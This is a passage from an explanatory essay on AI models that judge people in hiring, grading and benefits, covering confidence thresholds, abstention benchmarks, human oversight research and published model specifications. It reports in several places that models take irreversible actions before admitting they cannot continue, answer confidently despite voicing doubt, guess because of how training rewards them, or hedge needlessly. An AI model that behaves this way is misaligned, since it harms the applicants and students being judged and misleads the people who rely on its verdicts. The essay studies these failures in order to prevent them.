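P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the highest disagreement rate the deployer will accept. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky sample of cases can still produce a bad threshold. With α and δ both at 0.1, at least 90% of the samples the method might draw will produce a threshold that gives at least 90% agreement.

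A model with poor confidence estimates would satisfy the guarantee by deciding very few cases. Jung and colleagues therefore use a better estimate, called simulated annotators. They show the model a few past judgements by one person and ask for a verdict, repeat this with examples from other people, and average the probabilities. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. To save money, they start with a cheap model and move to a stronger one (the "escalate" in the title) only when the cheap one isn't confident enough. If none of the models is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

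With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot replies, the full method decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 54.4% of them. The models tended to abstain on cases people found hard. Human judges agreed with one another 90% of the time on the cases the system decided and 82% on those it didn't.

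The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the ones used to set the threshold. An employer that sets a threshold on applications for accounting jobs can't use it for nursing jobs, or keep it after changing the model or the prompt. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change, setting the threshold on replies from some chatbots and applying it to replies from others, and the guarantee held. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, thresholds sometimes failed even on new cases from the same kind of task.

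Even when the cases match, the guarantee covers only agreement with people, so a model that copies a biased hiring panel can satisfy it. The guarantee is also an average over all the decided cases. A screener could agree with recruiters on 95% of the applicants it advances and 60% of those it rejects, and still meet a 90% target if it rejects few enough people. Setting a separate threshold for rejections, with its own sample, would fix this.

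### Sending uncertain grades to teachers

Grading suits selective decisions because a school can have teachers mark a sample to find out how often the model is wrong. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes several earlier systems that graded selectively. One used a development set to choose a confidence threshold that would keep scoring errors within a limit, and human graders marked every answer for which the model's confidence fell below it.

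Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, built a newer version around a language model that they had trained to grade short answers. Before correction, the model gave confidences near 0.99 even when it was wrong. The researchers corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each possible grade by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

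P(grade) = e^(score of that grade / T) / Σ e^(score of each grade / T)

If the model gives one grade a raw score of 4 and the only alternative a score of 0, its confidence in the first grade is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2, but it picks the same grade either way. The researchers choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on answers that teachers have already marked. This makes the confidence figure more accurate, but it does little to help a model that is about as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its correct ones.

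Answers below the threshold go to a teacher, and the system trains on the teacher's corrections before the next round. On three sets of short answers, it graded 35% to 65% of the answers automatically, with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. The kappa was 0.347 lower on the answers it passed to teachers, so it mostly referred the answers that needed a teacher.

The system adjusts its confidence after each round using the answers it accepted, but in a live exam no teacher would have marked those. A school would need teachers to mark a random sample of them, or the system could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

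### How often models abstain when they should

A deployer can set a threshold for answering, but in a chat the model has to decide for itself when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer. Some of these left out a necessary fact, some rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer. The researchers counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstaining, including one that pointed out the problem or expressed doubt.

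Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions but not its abstention, which got worse on some questions. Both reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

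The researchers suspect the training is the cause, because it rewards correct final answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a related argument about tests. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions, which puts Chow's rule into the prompt. For example, if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

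The models in AbstentionBench date from the period of GPT-4o and o1, but later reasoning models show the same weakness. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Training helped, but one trained model still noticed the problem in 77.8% of cases and abstained in only 63.6%. This gap nearly disappeared when the researchers trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to abstain less well than ordinary ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

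The latest models differ mainly in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. A model that abstains often may therefore be generally cautious and no better at recognising when it should abstain.

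Some new models are good at admitting that they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. But recalling a fact is a different task from judging a job applicant's file, where the model may know plenty about the job but too little about the applicant.

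Models that act on their judgements can also abstain too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The model should act in one version of each task and stop in the other, which differed by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some models took an irreversible step and only then said they couldn't continue. In hiring, a model that did this might send a rejection email before noticing that the second page of the résumé hadn't loaded. A model should finish its checks before it takes any step it can't undo.

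A simple instruction can help a model abstain when it should. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, told small models in two sentences to answer a question if the information allowed it and otherwise to abstain. With this instruction, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 74.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, and was almost as accurate as before on the answerable ones. Brief training on a single unanswerable problem raised the figure to 86.1%, but made the model wrongly abstain on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. A deployer should give the model explicit permission to abstain and then test it on both answerable and unanswerable cases.

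### Objections to abstaining

Abstention can affect groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a classifier skip its least confident cases can improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups.

| | Local degrees | Foreign degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when it decides every case | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
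| Cases it refers | 100 (12.5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Errors among the cases it still decides | 21 of 700 (3%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to about 5%, but accuracy barely improves for applicants with foreign degrees, and half of them have to wait for a reviewer. The paper predates today's language models, so it doesn't show how often this happens when they judge people. It did find that abstention can work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it starts abstaining.

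A deployer should therefore measure coverage and errors by group. If one group does worse, the best remedy is usually better evidence, such as a guide to foreign qualifications. Setting a different threshold for each group would require knowing or guessing each person's group, and in employment it could be unlawful discrimination.

Delay also does harm, especially to someone waiting for housing or a benefit. The decision rule can include this harm in the loss assigned to a review. If waiting adds 0.5 to that loss in the hiring example, the model should advance applicants above 0.25 instead of 0.5, and reject those below 0.15 instead of 0.1. Most of the cases that no longer need a review are then decided in the applicant's favour. A benefits office may do better to pay provisionally while a caseworker checks the file, provided it doesn't later demand the money back from people who applied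 honestly. The needless abstentions that Castleman and colleagues counted are another reason to include the harm of delay.

A third complaint is that people ignore a model that hedges constantly. They would be right to, because a warning on all 200 applications doesn't help anyone choose which to check. A model should hedge only when its doubt could change what the reader does, and it should state the reason for the doubt. A recruiter can act on "the licence may have expired in March" but not on "this assessment may contain errors". A model with no specific doubt should give its verdict plainly.

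Confidence thresholds don't catch confident errors, and this objection has no complete answer. Raising the threshold doesn't help much because these errors are already at the top of the scale. Asking a second model may not catch them either. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, researchers took the wrong answers in which JEV was most confident and had other language models judge the same cases. The other models repeated the wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts.

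Checks that don't rely on the model's confidence can find some of these errors. A program can check the model's quotations, as in Alsayed's study, and a person can read a random sample of the confident verdicts, with extra rejections included. If 4% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 75 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding one won't identify the rest, but it will show the deployer that they exist and may reveal what they have in common.

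## What human review adds and where it fails

Having a person review a model's judgments helps only if that person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a model judges 1,000 applications for housing support and gets 80 wrong, and caseworkers then review all 1,000. If the caseworkers correct a quarter of the model's errors, 60 of them remain, compared with 20 if they correct three quarters.

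Caseworkers can also overturn correct verdicts. If they correct three quarters of the 80 errors but wrongly change 5% of the 920 correct verdicts, they add 46 errors and the total is 66. If they correct only a quarter and wrongly change the same 5%, the total is 106, which is worse than the 80 errors without review. Nobody can tell whether having a person check every result reduces errors until both rates have been measured.

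### Automation bias

People who use automated systems tend to rely on them too much and discount information that contradicts them, which researchers call automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag. A recruiter might reject a good applicant because the model did, or fail to notice a forged certificate because the model's summary didn't mention it.

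The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A screening tool that lets reviewers accept a verdict with one click but makes them fill in a long form to change it will probably discourage corrections too.

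Language models may add to the problem because they explain their verdicts fluently, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. The hiring audits showed that a well-written explanation can still be a poor guide to how the model reached its decision.

### How people respond to biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring recommendation. They analysed the choices of 528 US participants recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to favour one group, and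 the researchers recorded which.

Each participant did this four times, first with no recommendations and then with simulated AI recommendations of varying bias. The moderate bias towards White applicants matched the bias the researchers had measured in three real models. In the severe versions, the AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

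| Recommendations shown | Share favouring White applicants | Estimated share of participants choosing more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

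Participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and they resisted slightly when it was severe. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those applicants.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely they associate race with status. This may have helped, shifting their choices by about 13% towards applicants whom stereotypes would not favour. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant.

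The four men in the experiment were equally qualified, so following the recommendation in any single round was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would choose a clearly worse applicant on an AI's recommendation. The discrimination appears only across many rounds, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't detect it, and the deployer has to look for it in the totals.

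Professionals with money at stake behaved differently. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done at adding numbers, or how much of a loan the applicant had repaid. Some participants had no AI, while others saw grades from a statistical model (not a language model) that either used or ignored gender and nationality.

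The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. The discriminatory model still changed who was picked. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model replaced it with a preference for men. Neither model removed the preference for German applicants.

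Reviewers relied on the AI too much in one experiment and too little in the other, and in both the AI's bias affected the final decisions. The difference may come from the pay, the participants' experience or the four-minute limit, and the two studies can't separate these. A deployer therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will rely on the AI too much, or that they will rely on it too little.

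### When the model gathers evidence for a person

Two sets of field experiments give a better picture of people and AI working together. In both, an AI interviewed applicants and recruiters then made the decisions.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and an automated match score, or to one who also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on both shortlists without knowing which list each applicant came from. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

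The interviews seem to have helped by testing the skills that applicants claimed on their résumés. In a second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who watched 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's findings on whether applicants had a skill. But 75% of applicants invited to an AI interview never completed it, so the employer got better information partly by giving applicants more work. Passing a final interview also doesn't show that someone will do the job well, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

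In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test, and offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

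In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. They attribute the benefit largely to consistency, because the AI's interviews varied less than those of many recruiters while still responding to each applicant. Recruiters may also have judged differently because those in the human group had conducted the interviews themselves and those in the AI group had not, which could account for part of the benefit.

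About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those conducted by humans. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

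Neither study tested whether recruiters catch a model's wrong verdicts, but they suggest that a person can make good use of a model that supplies new, relevant evidence.

### People deciding alone

A model whose judgments people review should be compared with what people would do without it, and people are inconsistent. *CHiLLER* (2026), a paper on a grading system with teacher review, notes that fatigue and the order of the scripts can lead a teacher to give similar answers different grades. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no racial preference when they worked alone, but the résumé experiments on real employers found that employers did have one.

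People who overrule a formal score can also do worse than the score. According to Aka and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues found in a 2018 study that managers who overrode a job test's recommendations hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected.

How long someone stays is only one sign of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably prefer a better worker who leaves sooner. The study also concerned tests built for hiring, and managers might do better when they override a general-purpose language model that was given an unvalidated prompt. Still, the result is a reason not to treat frequent overrides as proof of good review.

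### Green's critique of human oversight

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving reviewers discretion to override the algorithm often makes decisions worse, because they tend to override it in the wrong cases. US judges, for example, have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and have sometimes treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Requiring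 reviewers to understand the system may not help either, since explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Worse, the promise of oversight can lead officials to adopt a bad algorithm that they wouldn't trust to decide alone, because they assume somebody will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the reviewer takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose and sold the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

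He would require agencies to justify in writing why a decision should involve an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Human oversight does sometimes work. Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he doubts it could fix its problems. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores, which are harder to check than a claim about what a résumé contains.

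Another reply is that human review does more than reduce errors. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness and draws on European court rulings, including the SCHUFA case. A caseworker can listen to an applicant, recognise that a rule doesn't fit and answer for the decision. If the caseworker has time to listen, this is a good reason to involve a person even when the model is slightly more accurate.

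Green's argument is strongest against using human review to excuse a model that performs badly. It is weaker when the model already performs well and the deployer measures what the reviewers add. The argument also applies to language models that end every rejection with "a human should review this", which makes the process look safer without giving the reviewer any useful information.

### What makes review effective

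The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the model's. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But the reviewer then does all the work the model was supposed to save. A school could limit that work by having teachers mark a random tenth of the scripts, plus every script near a grade boundary, before seeing the model's marks.

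In a less demanding version, the model lists what it found on each criterion, and the reviewer forms a view before seeing the verdict. This protects less well because the model chose the evidence, and Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised. Reviewers therefore need the original documents too, and should sometimes read them before the model's list.

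*Trusting the Tool* reports that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A recruiter can check "page 2 gives the licence's expiry date as 3 March" in seconds, but to check "lacks strategic vision" she would have to assess the applicant from scratch.

Reviewers also need enough time. A caseworker who reviews 400 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified applicant because real recruiters work at a similar pace, and that wasn't enough to stop the bias. If an office doesn't have time to review every file carefully, it should carefully review a smaller number, chosen by the methods in the previous section.

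A reviewer must also be free to disagree. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews, professionals were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI. An employer that sets a target of 95% agreement with the model discourages reviewers from overriding it. Employers should specify who can change a verdict and who can change the rule behind it. In the hiring system that Roy and colleagues designed, an ordinary recruiter can request an assessment, but only a designated administrator can authorise an exception to a job requirement.

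A deployer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting invented cases with a known wrong verdict. Wilson and colleagues used an unqualified applicant in a similar way. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, although the AI never recommended him. If an office plants 40 wrong verdicts and its caseworkers catch 12, their true catch rate is probably between about 18% and 45%. The office should tell caseworkers that it plants cases, and should also check how often they overturn correct verdicts.

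Records of overrides also help. If a model is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers change 2% of its verdicts, they can't be correcting more than a quarter of its errors. The records should show which way each change went and which groups benefited, because reviewers can introduce their own bias. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for this reason.

Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which Green lists as worth testing. This might stop careless changes, but it also makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, and the labelling experiment suggests that people would then correct fewer errors. It would be fairer to ask reviewers for a one-line reason whether they agree or disagree.

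There is less evidence about human review in grading. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) valued AI for a fast first round of feedback but wanted to keep the final decision. Their accounts show that they are willing to review AI grades, but not how many wrong grades they catch.

### Notice and appeal

The person being judged often knows something that a reviewer can't find in the file. Carla knows whether she was on sick leave when her case numbers fell. The faulty essay scores in Massachusetts were discovered because the state sent out preliminary results and a teacher recognised that some were wrong.

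A useful notice tells the person that a model contributed to the decision, lists the facts it relied on, and explains how to correct them, by what date and with whom. "We used automated tools in assessing your application" discloses the model's involvement but gives the applicant no facts to dispute. Where possible, the notice should arrive before the decision takes effect, since a correction does little for a rental applicant once someone else has the flat.

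Appeals can't replace review. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Suppose 50 of the 80 errors in the housing example are wrongful refusals. If one in ten of those applicants appeals and half of the appeals succeed, the office corrects only two or three errors. Nobody will appeal against the other 30 errors, which gave people support they didn't qualify for.

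A person who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and read the applicant's account before seeing the model's verdict. A successful appeal is also evidence that the model may have made the same mistake in other cases. If it mistook one applicant's loan for income, the office should search for other files with that mistake instead of waiting for those applicants to complain.

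### What the model's answer can contribute

A model can't give a reviewer more time or authority, but it can make the reviewer's work easier to do well.

| Feature of good review | What the model can do | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the verdict | Give findings and quotations for each criterion, with page numbers, and put the verdict last or in a separate field | Show them in that order, alongside the original documents |
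| Independent first judgement | In a chat, offer to hold back its view until the reviewer has decided | Hide the verdict until the reviewer has entered a decision |
| Time | Keep the findings short and point out what most needs checking | Limit the number of cases per reviewer |
| Authority | Identify the points that are a matter of judgement | Let reviewers change results without penalty |
| Planted cases | Help write them in advance | Insert them, score them and keep them out of real records |
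| Override records | Give a separate finding for each criterion, so that the record shows which one the reviewer changed | Store the original verdict, the change and the reason |
| Notice and appeal | Draft a plain account of the facts it used and what could change the result | Send it, and appoint someone new to hear appeals |

The model should also include the best evidence against its view, because a reviewer who sees only the supporting evidence will usually agree with it. If the model recommends rejecting an applicant for lack of management experience, it should quote the line in the application about running a team of volunteers and explain why it gave that line little weight.

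In the earlier example, a household's grown-up son sometimes sends money, and the limit for support is €1,800 a month. If the model returns "probably ineligible, 62% confidence", the caseworker may simply accept a guess. The model would do better to report that the payslips on page 2 show €1,650 a month, that the bank statements on page 5 show €200 from the son in March and again in May, and that the rule doesn't specify whether such money counts. If it counts, the household was over the limit in those two months and under it in the others. The caseworker then knows that the question to decide is whether the son's money counts. If the office sends the same report to the household, the parents can reply, for example, that their son was paying back a loan.

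## Writing the conduct into a specification

A model is more likely to give the caseworker a report like that if somebody has trained or told it to. A specification can set out what the model should write, while usage policies bind customers. An employer that rejects applicants without human review may be breaking its agreement with OpenAI, but the agreement doesn't cover what the model should write about the next résumé.

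According to its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) keeps the two apart because many breaches of its usage policies depend on what people do with a reply after the model has written it. OpenAI therefore deals with these breaches mainly outside the model. For example, the same essay score could be used as feedback or to reject someone.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. A deployer can change rules at the next level, and either a deployer or a user can change rules at the level below that by explicit instruction. Guidelines are the lowest level, and a cue can be enough to override them, as when a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The table shows the rules that matter most for judging people, as of October 2025.

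| Rule | Level | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions or state assumptions when a request is unclear | Guideline | An instruction from the deployer or user, or a cue |
| Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does | Guideline | An instruction from the deployer or user, or a cue |
| Don't put a number on that uncertainty | Guideline | An explicit request from the deployer or user |
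| Keep to the requested format when a program will read the reply | Guideline | An instruction from the deployer or user, or a cue |
| Don't mislead the user, the deployer or third parties | User | An explicit instruction from OpenAI, the deployer or the user |
| Don't favour anyone for a protected trait, unless the law or context requires it | Root | Nothing |

The model should normally attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer, but it should ask first if the likely harm from a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of asking. When a user sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle, for example, the model should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it is ibuprofen. The manager's notes on her five employees are a similar case.

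OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse. The model can therefore ask the manager whether the company is cutting a role, because the answer changes what advice is useful, but it shouldn't question her to test her motives.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. The model should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. OpenAI defines that harm as the consequences "to the user", which fits poorly when the user is a recruiter and the applicant bears the consequences. In a later sentence, OpenAI calls for more caution in any high-stakes situation, so a model can reasonably count harm to the applicant too, but only by reading the rule generously.

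OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when to abstain. Under Chow's rule, that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the ranking doesn't specify.

The default against numbers means the model should write "I think" or "it might be", not "73% confident". This is a good default for a chat because stated confidence matched accuracy poorly in the grading studies. A deployer can ask for confidence figures if it has checked them against its own cases. The model can still give a range for an uncertain quantity, such as a score between 70 and 80 for an essay.

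The fairness rule is the rule most clearly about people being judged. OpenAI illustrates it with two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem. If Mike gets 5 out of 5 and Maria gets 4.5, the model has broken the rule. The example is a paired test with a single pair. The rule is at root level, so a recruiter can't switch it off.

The rule is less clear about criteria that stand in for a protected trait, as graduation year does for age, or that are lawful in one setting but not in another. In two of OpenAI's other examples, the model declines to write a roommate advertisement that excludes white people but writes one that excludes parents. Excluding parents may be reasonable for a shared flat, but a landlord who turned away tenants for having children would usually be breaking US housing law. The example doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

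### Later versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes are relevant to judging people, because requests to do so often contain an unsupported premise, such as "Carla has slowed down".

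The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, so OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. When a model judges an application, the applicant is one of the people affected.

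The update also changed some defaults, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so a deployer that relies on a particular default should check the current text. The broad approach seems to have survived, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

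### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules than the Model Spec does and more on the model's own judgement. Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should act on, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, operators (those who build products on Claude) and users. The person Claude is asked to judge is usually not a principal.

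Claude should take the wellbeing of other people into account. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. Anthropic also expects Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, who would not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. Claude should also be open about how confident it is.

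For hiring or grading, an examiner is a closer comparison than a negotiator. She works for the exam board and takes its instructions, but she owes every candidate a fair mark. Negotiation is a poor comparison because an applicant isn't the employer's opponent, and both usually gain from an accurate assessment.

Anthropic's firmest protections are for users. Operators can limit what Claude does for users but can't make it work against them, and Claude should refuse to help an operator illegally discriminate against users. An applicant whose résumé arrives through a recruiter's software isn't a user, so these protections don't expressly cover her. She depends on Claude's general duty to weigh harms to third parties, in which fairness is one of many values Claude has to balance.

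### What the published rules leave open

Both companies give the judged person's interests some weight, but neither specifies how to balance them against the requester's wishes. Suppose a recruiter wants 400 résumés cut to 20 and adds, "no notes about missing information, please". Under the October 2025 Spec, expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so he can turn it off, even though the applicants would benefit most from the notes and have no say. The rule against misleading third parties is harder to override, but an explicit instruction can override that too.

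The other open problem is the one-word answer. OpenAI tells the model that when a program will read its reply, it should produce exactly what the prompt asks for without asking questions, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. If the best answer won't fit the format, the model should usually give the best one that does. It should refuse only if every answer in that format would break a higher-priority rule. In OpenAI's example, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. The model has to break the format because either answer would reveal private information.

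Doubt alone doesn't seem to justify breaking the format, so a model prompted through a recruiter's program for a "yes" or "no" will probably guess when a résumé lists no licence. The Spec's rule against lies of omission could support the opposite conclusion, since a bare "no" hides that the model couldn't tell. For consequential judgements, a specification should settle this conflict in advance so that the model doesn't have to resolve it afresh for every résumé.

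### A sample specification

The specification below covers six common situations. A deployer can override a rule only in its written instructions to the model, while a requester can do so in the conversation. A teacher who uses a chatbot on her own is both deployer and requester, unless her school has set the rules.

| Condition | Required behaviour | Who may override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
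| **Practice feedback:** someone asks about their own work and no decision depends on the answer | Give the feedback, with a mark if they ask for one. Don't add warnings about high-stakes use. | Requester or deployer | A student asks for a mark out of 10 on a practice speech. The model gives it a 6 and suggests a shorter opening. |
| **A grade that counts** | Mark each criterion and quote the words that support the mark. Near a boundary, give a range and explain what it depends on. | The deployer may change the scale and rubric. Nobody may have the model hide a known doubt. | A nursing student's care plan earns 48 or 52, depending on whether one mention of checking the patient counts as "monitoring". The pass mark is 50. |
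| **A ranking** | Assess each person separately on the stated criteria. Report ties, and don't invent a reason to break them. | The deployer may set weights and a lawful tie-break rule. | Three of eight applicants for a flat meet every condition. The model reports a tie, and the landlord's published rule favours the earliest application. |
| **An adverse verdict on thin evidence** | Record "insufficient evidence", name what is missing, and ask for it or refer the case. | The deployer may treat a file as incomplete if it told people what to send. Nobody may have the model record a gap as a failure. | A delivery driver's application doesn't mention her driving record. The model asks for it and doesn't mark her as unsafe. |
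| **An unlawful criterion** | Decline to apply it, tell the requester, and offer to do the rest. Don't use a substitute for it. | Nobody. The deployer may point to a law that permits the criterion. | A landlord wants families with children at the bottom of the list. The model offers to rank everyone on income and references. |
| **An unanswerable question** | Give no verdict and no percentage. Explain why the material can't answer the question and what might. | Nobody may require a verdict. | A manager forwards an email and asks whether the employee who wrote it is really ill. The model replies that the email can't show this and suggests following the company's sickness policy. |

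Mowshowitz's complaint applies to this table too, because most of its examples are easy. A specification also needs borderline cases for each rule, preferably in pairs where changing one fact changes the right response.

Suppose a recruiter wants to reject everyone without a driving licence. If the job is delivering parcels, the model should apply the rule. If it is an office job with two client visits a year, the rule isn't obviously unlawful, but it may exclude people who can't drive because of a disability, so the model should ask whether employees could take a taxi or train instead. If the recruiter then explains that the clients are on remote farms, the model can apply the rule and record the reason. Without both cases in the specification, a model could learn to object to every licence requirement or to none.

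Another difficult case is an applicant for a nursery job who has sent no background-check certificate. The rule on thin evidence prevents the model from rejecting her for the gap, but a model that has learned to be generous about gaps might advance her, even though she would be working with small children. Missing evidence shouldn't produce a favourable verdict either, so the model should give no verdict until somebody has seen the certificate.

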